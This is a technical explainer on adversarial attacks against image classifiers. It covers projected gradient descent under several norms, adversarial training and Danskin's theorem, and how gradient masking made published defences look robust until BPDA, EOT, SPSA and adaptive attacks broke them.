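Suppose ε is 0.1 and a step ends at a displacement of (0.3, 0.4) from x. The L∞ projection changes the displacement to (0.1, 0.1). The original displacement has an L2 length of 0.5, so the L2 projection divides it by five, which keeps its direction and gives (0.06, 0.08).

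Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Under L∞, clipping to the ball and then to the pixel range gives the nearest allowed point, because both limits apply to each pixel separately. Under L2, the same two steps give an allowed point, but not always the nearest.

### Why L1 is harder

Under L1, the steepest step changes only the input value with the largest gradient. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, so changing one per step is slow. Some attacks therefore change a fixed number of the values with the largest gradients at each step.

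The pixel range also matters more for L1 attacks. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) used an L1 radius of 12 for small colour photographs, where the usual radii are 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. No colour value can change by more than 1, so a perturbation that uses the full L1 radius must change at least twelve values. They derived the steepest step that respects both the L1 radius and the pixel range. It pushes the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the next, until the total change reaches the radius ε. For random images, this step changes more than 2ε values on average.

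Earlier L1 attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped to the pixel range, which can leave much of the allowed change unused. For example, suppose two pixels start at (0.9, 0.5), ε is 0.5, and a step brings their displacement from the original to (0.6, 0.3). Projection onto the L1 ball subtracts 0.2 from each component, giving (0.4, 0.1). The first pixel cannot rise above 1, so clipping reduces the displacement to (0.1, 0.1), a total change of 0.2. The nearest displacement that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.3), a total change of 0.4. Croce and Hein showed that projecting exactly onto the set that satisfies both limits takes about as much computation as projecting onto the ball alone, and it improved almost every attack they tried it on.

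### Step size, step count and radius

With sign steps of size α, a pixel's value can change by at most αT in T steps. If the attack starts from the original image, αT must be at least ε for a pixel to reach the edge of its allowed range. With a random start, a pixel may begin at one edge and need to move 2ε to reach the other.

For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and 40 steps, so a pixel could move by at most 0.4 within a range 0.6 wide. For small colour photographs, they used ε = 8, α = 2 and 7 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, so a pixel could move by at most 14 within a range 16 wide. Neither setting lets every pixel cross the whole range, but their longer attacks do, with 100 steps for digits and 20 for photographs.

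A larger step crosses the range sooner but can jump over a narrow region of wrong labels. Doldo and colleagues used a step of ε/4, which crosses the full range in eight steps, and noted that it is often a good choice but not the best for every model. With that step and ε = 4/255, the attack needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier.

### A worked example

Let the perturbation set be the box where d₁ and d₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

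m = c − d₁ − 0.5d₂ + 3 · max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 1)

The last term is a ReLU. It is zero where d₁ + d₂ is below 1, and the gradient of m there is (−1, −0.5). Where the sum is above 1, the gradient is (2, 2.5). The two regions meet along the line d₁ + d₂ = 1. The attack lowers m, so a sign step raises both inputs by α below the line and lowers both by α above it. On the line, software normally sets the slope of the ReLU to zero, so the attack raises both inputs there too.

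Start at (0, 0) with c = 0.6. A single sign step of length 1 goes to (1, 1), where m is 2.1, and fails. Steps of 0.25 do better:

| Step | Point | m with c = 0.6 | m with c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.975 | 1.275 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.15 | 0.15 |

With c = 0.6, the second step finds a violation. The run then alternates between (0.75, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5) forever. A program that returned only its last point would report success after ten steps and failure after eleven. Doldo and colleagues often saw PGD fall into such cycles on real image classifiers.

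The true minimum of m is −0.4, at (1, 0), and the run never gets near it. A smaller step would not help, because every point on the path lies on the diagonal d₁ = d₂, where m never falls below −0.15.

With c = 0.9, the diagonal contains no violation, so the run finds none, although there is one at (1, 0), where m is −0.1. A run that starts at (0.8, −0.3), where m is 0.25, does find a violation. One step leads to (1.05, −0.05), and the projection moves this to (1, −0.05), where m is −0.075.

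The kind of step also matters. Taking steps of length 0.25 along the gradient itself, from the original start at (0, 0), leads to a violation on the 14th step, near (1, 0.03). With this rule, upward and downward steps are not exact opposites, so the path drifts along the crease towards (1, 0). The difference is usually smaller on real networks. According to Doldo and colleagues, attacks that do not use the sign often perform about as well as sign-based ones, given enough iterations.

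#### What restarts add

With c = 0.9, the violations fill a triangle near (1, 0) that covers 0.6% of the box. Runs that take sign steps of 0.25 reach this triangle within four steps from at least 10.6% of the box. For example, every start with d₁ of at least 0.75 and d₂ between −0.45 and −0.21 reaches it in one step.

Twenty random starts with four steps each therefore find a violation with probability at least 89%, using 100 model evaluations. Testing 100 random points without gradient steps finds one only 45% of the time.

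These figures hold for one function of two variables. On a real network, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to a violation, so the number of failed restarts does not give a probability that the model is safe.

### The saddle-point formulation

Mądry and colleagues put the attack inside the training problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

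The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training. Together they form a saddle-point problem. When the cross-entropy is below 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so if the true maximum over Δ stays below 0.69, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label. PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss under PGD does not guarantee this.

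Problems of this form go back to the work of the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. They had also been studied for decades in robust optimisation, a field that looks for solutions that stay good under the worst error in the data. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) had already applied the idea to neural networks in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. They used the same min-max problem, with an "uncertainty set" around each training example, and showed that the adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues was close to a special case. They considered it impractical to solve the inner problem fully for every weight update, so they took one ascent step on the inputs and then one descent step on the weights. They tried the steepest ascent step under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms. With the L1 step, changing a single pixel was enough to make a network misread some digits.

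They collected 1,203 adversarial digits, all of which an ordinary network misclassified. Retrained networks labelled up to 80% of these digits correctly, and the figure for small colour photographs was 65%. These tests were weaker than their theory, because the images came from attacks on the original network and the attacks on the retrained networks took only one step.

Mądry and colleagues cite a similar evaluation by Shaham and colleagues that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. With pixels between 0 and 1, any ε of 0.5 or more lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give these identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

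### Adversarial training

For each batch of training images, the method of Mądry and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run PGD on each image against the current network, from one random start.
2. Replace the images with the results, but keep the correct labels.
3. Update the weights on this altered batch in the ordinary way.

Repeated restarts within a batch are unnecessary because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. The main drawback is that seven PGD steps require seven forward and backward passes before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eight times as long.

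### Danskin's theorem

The third step treats the adversarial image as fixed data. But the worst perturbation changes when the weights change, so it is not obvious that the gradient at the old perturbation improves the network. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s.

Let φ(θ) be the maximum over δ of the loss. The theorem assumes that the perturbation set is closed and bounded and that the gradient with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. Then the slope of φ in a direction h is

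the maximum, over every δ* that attains the highest loss, of h · (gradient with respect to θ at δ*)

If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the highest loss, the worst-case loss φ is differentiable, and its gradient equals the gradient of the loss with δ* held fixed, so there is no need to differentiate through the attack. A small enough step against this gradient lowers φ.

Real networks do not meet these conditions. ReLU layers create kinks where the gradient jumps, as do max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in a patch. Mądry and colleagues argue that this is harmless in practice because the kinks make up a vanishingly small share of all points. Their argument is plausible for a single calculation, but it does not make the theorem apply.

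Another difficulty is that PGD finds local maxima, which may not be global. Mądry and colleagues respond by shrinking the perturbation set to a region where the local maximum is also the global one. The theorem then covers the worst loss within that region, so the update reduces the loss on the adversarial example that the attack found but may not reduce it on a worse one elsewhere. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is solved only approximately, but notes that the method works well in practice against the perturbations used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the inner solution is far from optimal, and that practitioners commonly stop the inner search early.

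#### When several perturbations are equally bad

A corollary in the paper's appendix also states, incorrectly, that for any exact maximiser, a step against the gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false when several perturbations share the maximum.

Volkan Cevher, one of the researchers who found the error, gives a simple counterexample in his slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ maximises the loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so training lowers θ and the worst-case loss goes up.

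In this example θ = 0 is already the best value, so no step could have helped. Adding a second weight shows that the method can also miss an improvement. Let the loss be 2θ₁δ + θ₂, which makes the worst-case loss 2|θ₁| + θ₂. At (0, 0), the choice δ = 1 gives the gradient (2, 1). A step of size t against it leads to (−2t, −t), where the worst-case loss is 4t − t = 3t, which is above the starting value of 0 for every positive t. Lowering θ₂ alone would have reduced the worst-case loss, and a step against (0, 1), the average of the gradients for δ = 1 and δ = −1, does this.

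The original proof shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss. If that loss were smooth, a step in the opposite direction would lower it. At a kink, steps in both directions can raise the loss, as they do for |θ| at zero.

Exact ties between perturbations for the highest loss may be rare, but training tends to move towards them, since reducing the worst loss often brings several high losses to the same level. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starts end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Near a tie, the gradient at a single maximiser is correct only for very small steps.

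Latorre and colleagues proposed a different way to calculate the update, which made networks robust faster early in training and was more stable on small colour photographs. But ordinary PGD training still performed better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales intermediate values, and the researchers could not explain why. The theorem therefore motivates adversarial training, but the evidence for using it is experimental.

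### How final losses concentrate

A network's loss is not concave in its input, so PGD could stop at many local maxima with very different loss values. Mądry and colleagues tested this on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They ran PGD 20 times from random points in the L∞ ball around the same image. The loss rose and levelled off within a small number of steps, and it ended at similar values in each run, especially on CIFAR-10. It ended much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

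They then took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image. The final losses formed a narrow distribution with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from that image would have moved away from those end points.

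For each of these images, none of the 100,000 starts produced an outlier, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts lead to a much higher loss. This is strong evidence about what more restarts of the same attack would find, but weaker evidence about the true maximum, because the restarts would miss a high peak that few paths lead to. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that such isolated maxima may exist, and exact verification has found adversarial examples that PGD missed.

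### Results on digits and small photographs

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers. After ordinary training it labelled 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, and 6.4% after FGSM with ε = 0.3. After PGD training, accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under FGSM. Under PGD it depended on the effort spent:

| PGD on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1 start | 20 starts |
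|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Running the attack from twenty starts instead of one raised the share of test images misclassified by about 2.5 to 3 percentage points. This is compatible with the narrow spread of final losses, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label of an image that is close to being misclassified. The lowest measured accuracy, 89.3%, is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

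For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared three ways of training the same wide residual network (a deep network with shortcuts between its layers), with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
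| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

A network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed this failure. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM, a one-step attack, produces a narrow range of perturbations, which the network learns to recognise. Training on PGD examples lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight percentage points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images, a result they called "far from satisfactory".

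Network size also affected how well training against PGD worked. Very small MNIST networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained this way they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8% and clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%.

#### What the digit network learned

The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters acted as thresholds that output zero for any pixel darker than a certain value. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so this removes most small changes to the dark background. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

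Mądry and colleagues also reported that the same network resisted L2 perturbations of up to 4.5, though it had trained only against L∞ changes. PGD may overstate this robustness because of the thresholds. A pixel below every threshold has a gradient of zero, which gives PGD no indication of which way to move it, even though an L2 attack is allowed to change the pixel by more than 0.3, enough to cross a threshold.

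### The "universal" first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the concentration of losses that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find much higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, which aims for security against attackers with limited computing power instead of against all conceivable ones. They considered PGD "universal" for current practice because nearly all large-scale machine learning relies on first-order methods.

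They measured much less than this. The experiment with 100,000 restarts covered ten images and repeated the same search with the same loss. They also attacked their trained networks in other ways, and none did better than the strongest PGD attack. With the Carlini–Wagner loss, accuracy was 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, but this test also used PGD to optimise, so it changed the loss and not the search method. With adversarial examples transferred from separately trained copies, accuracy was at least 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

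The paper describes its approach as a route to networks with "guaranteed" robustness, but its experiments show only that two adversarially trained networks resisted the gradient attacks then in use at a particular L∞ radius. The researchers published the networks and invited others to break them, which was a reasonable way to test a conjecture they could not prove.

The conjecture also doesn't specify a version of PGD. Under L1, Croce and Hein found that the PGD attacks in use were weaker than the best alternatives. They corrected the projection and let the number of changed pixels and the step size adapt during the run. With this attack, they showed that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness.

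## Attacks that fail without showing it, 2018 to 2019

PGD can find an adversarial example only if the gradient leads towards one. Near some images, a network's gradient is zero, random or misleading even though adversarial examples exist there. PGD then fails, and the measured accuracy is high although the model is not robust. This problem is called gradient masking, and it had already made defensive distillation look effective.

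Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined how many new defences relied on masked gradients. They started with the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a large machine learning conference, and left out two with provable guarantees and one whose designers claimed only black-box security. Seven of the remaining nine did rely on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, while staying within the limits the designers had chosen.

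| Defence | What it does | Images | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbouring data | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
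| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generative model | MNIST | 55% |

The third method's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended it only as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. The two methods without masked gradients were PGD training and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

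### Non-differentiable preprocessing

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the three-pixel classifier. Rounding leaves the cat image (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) unchanged. It also removes any 0.01 change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But rounding also leaves the earlier adversarial example, (0.1, 0.6, 0.7), unchanged, so its margin is still −0.2.

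Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences with a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

1. Run the image through the real defence and the network, and calculate the loss.
2. Backpropagate through the network as usual.
3. At the part that has no useful derivative, use the derivative of a similar, differentiable function instead.
4. Take a step, project, and start again from the new image.

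Many preprocessing steps change an ordinary image only slightly, so the identity function, whose derivative is 1, approximates them well enough. In the rounding example, BPDA therefore gives (3, −2, 1) as the gradient of the margin. A sign step of 0.04 leads to (0.16, 0.54, 0.76), which rounds back to the original image. A second step leads to (0.12, 0.58, 0.72), which rounds to (0.1, 0.6, 0.7), an image the classifier mislabels.

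BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong. The approximation should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack was optimising against a different model, which made it many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

A weak attack made thermometer encoding look more robust than it was. With ten levels, the colour values 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. The designers wrote a special attack for these codes and measured 50% accuracy, or 80% when they also used the attack for adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise in the backward pass, which brought the two figures down to 0% and 30%. PGD training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust, because the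 attack used in training was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

### Randomised defences

A defence that makes random choices has a different gradient each time it runs. Suppose it randomly picks one of three crops of an image, and raising a certain pixel changes the loss at a rate of +1 in two crops and −5 in the third. The average rate is −1, so an attack should lower the pixel to increase the loss. An attack that takes sign steps from one random crop at a time will raise it two times out of three.

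The repair is to average the gradient over the randomness. Athalye and colleagues took this method, expectation over transformation (EOT), from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which had used it to make adversarial objects that work from many viewpoints. At each step, the attack

1. draws k random settings of the defence,
2. calculates the gradient of the loss under each setting, and
3. averages the k gradients before taking a step and projecting.

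Averaging gradients works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Averaging k = 10 gradients was enough against stochastic activation pruning. The defense's designers had tested it only with a single step along one random gradient.

Random resizing and padding scales a 299-pixel image to a random size below 331 pixels and pads it to 331, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The strongest attack its designers tried optimised against a fixed set of these combinations and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible. EOT avoids going through all the combinations by drawing a fresh sample at each step. It reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten.

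Some of the input transformations, such as image quilting, are both random and non-differentiable. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from patches of clean pictures, and BPDA and EOT together broke it.

### Vanishing, exploding and saturated gradients

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN run an optimisation loop on the image before classifying it. Backpropagating through the loop multiplies together the derivatives of all its passes. If each of 200 passes halves the gradient, the result is about 10⁶⁰ times smaller, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and if each pass doubles the gradient, the result overflows.

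The PixelDefend paper described an attack on the whole system as impractical for this reason and reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the loop in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%.

They also described a third repair, a change of variables. Defense-GAN tries to replace an image with the nearest output of a generative model, so the attack can search over that model's inputs. Every candidate is then an image that a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. Adversarial examples of this kind exist, but the real defence doesn't find the nearest output exactly, so it alters them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the digits.

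Gradients can also disappear in the last few operations of a network, as they did in distilled networks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that applied log(exp(z)) to its outputs, which mathematically leaves them unchanged. On a computer with 32-bit numbers, however, exp(100) is too large to store, so the program replaces it with infinity and the gradient becomes unusable. Attacks succeeded once the operation was removed.

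### The measured attack as a surrogate

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at almost the same time and gave a general account of the problem. The quantity that matters is the adversarial risk L(θ), which is the average worst-case loss that PGD training tries to minimise. No one can usually calculate it exactly, so researchers run an attack f and report the loss at the point it returns:

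L̂(θ, f) = the average over (x, y) of loss(θ, f(x), y)

The difference between the worst-case risk and the measured risk, L − L̂, is the model's obscurity to the attack f. It cannot be negative, because the attack cannot return a point with a higher loss than the worst one. A defence can therefore lower L̂ either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for f to find. A designer who keeps whichever defence scores best against f may be selecting for obscurity.

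The same reasoning applies to any specification. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues point out that searching for counterexamples often leads developers to overestimate how consistently a model meets its specification.

#### Estimating the gradient from outputs

To test for obscurity, Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no backpropagation. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) moves all pixels at once in a random direction v, whose entries are each 1 or −1, and measures how the margin J changes:

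g = [ J(x + δv) − J(x − δv) ] / (2δ) · v

Each estimate takes two runs of the model, regardless of the number of pixels. The attack averages the estimates from n random directions, takes a step to lower the margin, and projects as PGD does.

A single estimate is poor, but the errors cancel on average. For the three-pixel classifier, whose margin is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, the possible directions give:

| Direction v | Slope of the margin along v | Estimate g |
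|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 6 | (6, −6, 6) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 4 | (4, −4, −4) |

The average is (3, −2, 1), the exact gradient. The four opposite directions give the same estimates.

The distance δ determines what the attack can detect. With the rounding defence, δ = 0.01 gives an estimate of zero, as backpropagation does. With δ = 0.06, each pixel of the cat image rounds to a different tenth, and the average estimate points in the right direction.

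#### The drops in accuracy

Uesato and colleagues rebuilt several defences, repeated the kind of evaluation their designers had used, and then ran stronger attacks. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, SPSA reduced the accuracy of a model defended by JPEG compression from 15% to 0%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%.

Other defences failed against attacks that did not use SPSA. One cleaned images with a denoising network and had won a competition in which attackers did not know the defence. Its designers' white-box test attacked only the classifier behind the denoiser, and accuracy was 75%. The denoiser is also differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through both networks and reduced accuracy to 0%. Another defence randomly resized and padded images. Gradient steps on the expected loss lowered its accuracy from 36% to 1%.

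They also tested a detector that flags improbable images. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples and wrongly flagged 1% of clean images. After they added the image's probability to the attack's objective, the detector caught none of the resulting examples.

The network trained with PGD was the exception. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This is only modest evidence that PGD was working properly on that network, because SPSA could have missed the same adversarial examples.

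### Rugged loss surfaces

A gradient can be correct at a point and still give the wrong direction for a larger step. Suppose that along some line the margin repeatedly rises by 0.01 over a distance of 0.001 and then drops suddenly by 0.02. The gradient is +10 almost everywhere, so an attack that uses it to lower the margin moves backwards, even though moving forwards by 0.1 would cross a hundred drops and lower the margin by 1.

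A defence called k-winners-take-all deliberately makes the loss surface discontinuous. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. If k is 1 and the two largest outputs are 2.00 and 1.99, a tiny change to the image can switch off the first unit and turn on the second. Tramèr and colleagues found that changes of less than 0.1% to the input could make the loss jump.

The designers claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original test. The loss went up and down without a trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the average slope around each point from 20,000 random perturbations. After 100 steps using these estimates, accuracy fell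 to 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence made adversarial training less effective.

### Too few steps and restarts

Some published tests stopped the attack before its loss had levelled off. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) retested a defence that combines several deliberately different networks. Its designers had tested it with 10 steps of PGD. Raising this to 100 steps lowered accuracy on 100 images from 48% to 0%.

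Restarts matter when only a few starting points lead to a violation. Logit pairing is a clear example. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) as an addition or alternative to adversarial training. It penalises differences between the logits of paired images during training. Adversarial logit pairing matches a clean image with its adversarial version, while clean logit pairing uses two clean images. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing add little computation because they need no attack during training. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

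Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained such networks and attacked them with more effort. On 1,000 handwritten digits, with ε = 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, they measured these accuracies:

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
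| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The strongest attack takes up to two million steps per image, compared with 40 for the weakest. The second column changes both the number of steps and the step size, so it does not show the effect of more steps alone. The last column adds only restarts, which removed most of the accuracy that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing still had.

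The loss surfaces of these networks had many local maxima, and on some images only a few of the 10,000 starts ended with a high loss. Mądry and colleagues had found that final losses clustered tightly over 100,000 restarts, but that evidently does not hold for every network.

Adversarial logit pairing resisted attacks on digits about as well as PGD training did, but it did worse on larger images. Mosbach and colleagues attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. They left open whether the remaining gains on other networks were real or came from a distorted loss surface.

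### Diagnostic checks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects checks that can expose a faulty attack even when nobody knows the model's true robustness. Several compare two attacks, one of which should always do at least as well as the other.

An attack's success rate should reach 100% as the perturbation limit ε grows, because an attacker with no limit can turn any image into one from another class. An attack that still fails at large ε is flawed. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this problem in the published tests of a classifier built on generative models, where accuracy on digits stayed above zero even at ε = 0.5. The check can miss masking confined to the neighbourhood of the original image, because an attack may cross that neighbourhood when ε is large and still find no adversarial example at the small ε of interest.

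Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks. If they do not, the iterative search is probably stuck. But the comparison shows nothing unusual if both attacks fail for the same reason. With the rounding defence, the gradient is zero at the cat image, so FGSM and the basic iterative method both return it unchanged.

A white-box attack should also beat a black-box attack, because it has more information. The original results for thermometer encoding contained evidence of a problem, because adversarial examples from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since averages can hide cases in which only the black-box attack succeeds.

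Later researchers have used SPSA for this purpose. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested training methods that give some images more weight than others. These methods tended not to improve accuracy under SPSA, which suggests that masking explains their gains under gradient attacks.

This check misses a weak white-box attack when the black-box attack is weak too, as happened with logit squeezing. With a larger step size and 200 steps, PGD left 39.0% accuracy and a single run of SPSA left 54.1%, so the white-box attack was stronger, as expected. But 10,000 restarts lowered accuracy to 5.0%. Carlini and colleagues add that the gradient-free attacks of the time did badly against randomised models. Tramèr and colleagues warn against relying on transferred examples, which typically succeed less than half the time and so can hardly disprove a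 claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 points. Finding none means little, because adversarial examples can fill a very small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. Sampling can also turn up errors that the perturbations did not cause. When Tramèr and colleagues tried thousands of random perturbations on the generative classifier, accuracy on digits fell below 50%. The drop came from the model's own randomness, which made it misclassify even an unchanged digit 5 to 10% of the time.

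Finally, doubling the number of steps should not increase the success rate. If it does, the attack had not finished. But an attack can stop improving without having found the worst case, as in the two-input example, where PGD alternates between the same two points forever.

Carlini and colleagues call their full checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. They expected some useless defences to pass every item, and noted that some of the strongest defences then known, including PGD training, did not pass them all.

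### Attacks adapted to one defence

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it after studying the complete defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers tested against such attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, using only known techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

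One of the thirteen adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. Its designers expected adversarial examples to be less stable under noise than ordinary images, and claimed to detect 71.4% of them at ε = 8/255. They had even tried PGD with EOT, with little success. Tramèr and colleagues saw that PGD produces examples with abnormally high confidence, which the test also picks up, and that averaging over the noise does not change this. They therefore altered the objective. They picked an ordinary image from another class and minimised

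‖Z(x′) − Z(target image)‖²

where Z(x′) is the list of logits for x′. The resulting examples look normal to the detector because their logits match those of a normal image. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. When the researchers applied EOT to the new objective, it caught none.

This example shows why a loss must be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Maximising cross-entropy makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label, but here that makes the input easier to detect, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed with the original loss.

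Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A defence can withstand every published attack and still fail against one that no one has devised yet. Pintor and colleagues note that deciding whether an attack is adaptive is mostly a matter of judgement. Two research groups can therefore test the same defence in good faith and report very different figures.

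Designers have also objected to how much the attacker is assumed to know. Image quilting's designers suggested that their defence might be stronger if the attacker lacked full details of the quilting process. This is a fair claim, but it concerns a weaker attacker than white-box robustness assumes. Athalye and colleagues more firmly reject limits on the attacker's computing time, arguing that a defence does not become more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

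### Automatic warnings

Although no program can design an adaptive attack, it can watch for signs that an attack has gone wrong. Pintor and colleagues defined six:

1. The gradient is zero, or calculating it causes an error.
2. The loss changes by at least 10% on average when the image moves by a tiny random amount.
3. The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that was not adversarial.
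4. The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
5. The result fools the substitute model used for the attack but not the real one.
6. The attack fails even without a limit on ε.

In tests on defences that other researchers had already broken, at least one indicator gave a warning for each faulty evaluation. No indicator gave a warning for PGD attacks on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, where the attacks were working properly. Some warnings have a simple fix, such as taking more steps. Warnings from the fifth and sixth indicators usually require a person to design a new loss or a better substitute.

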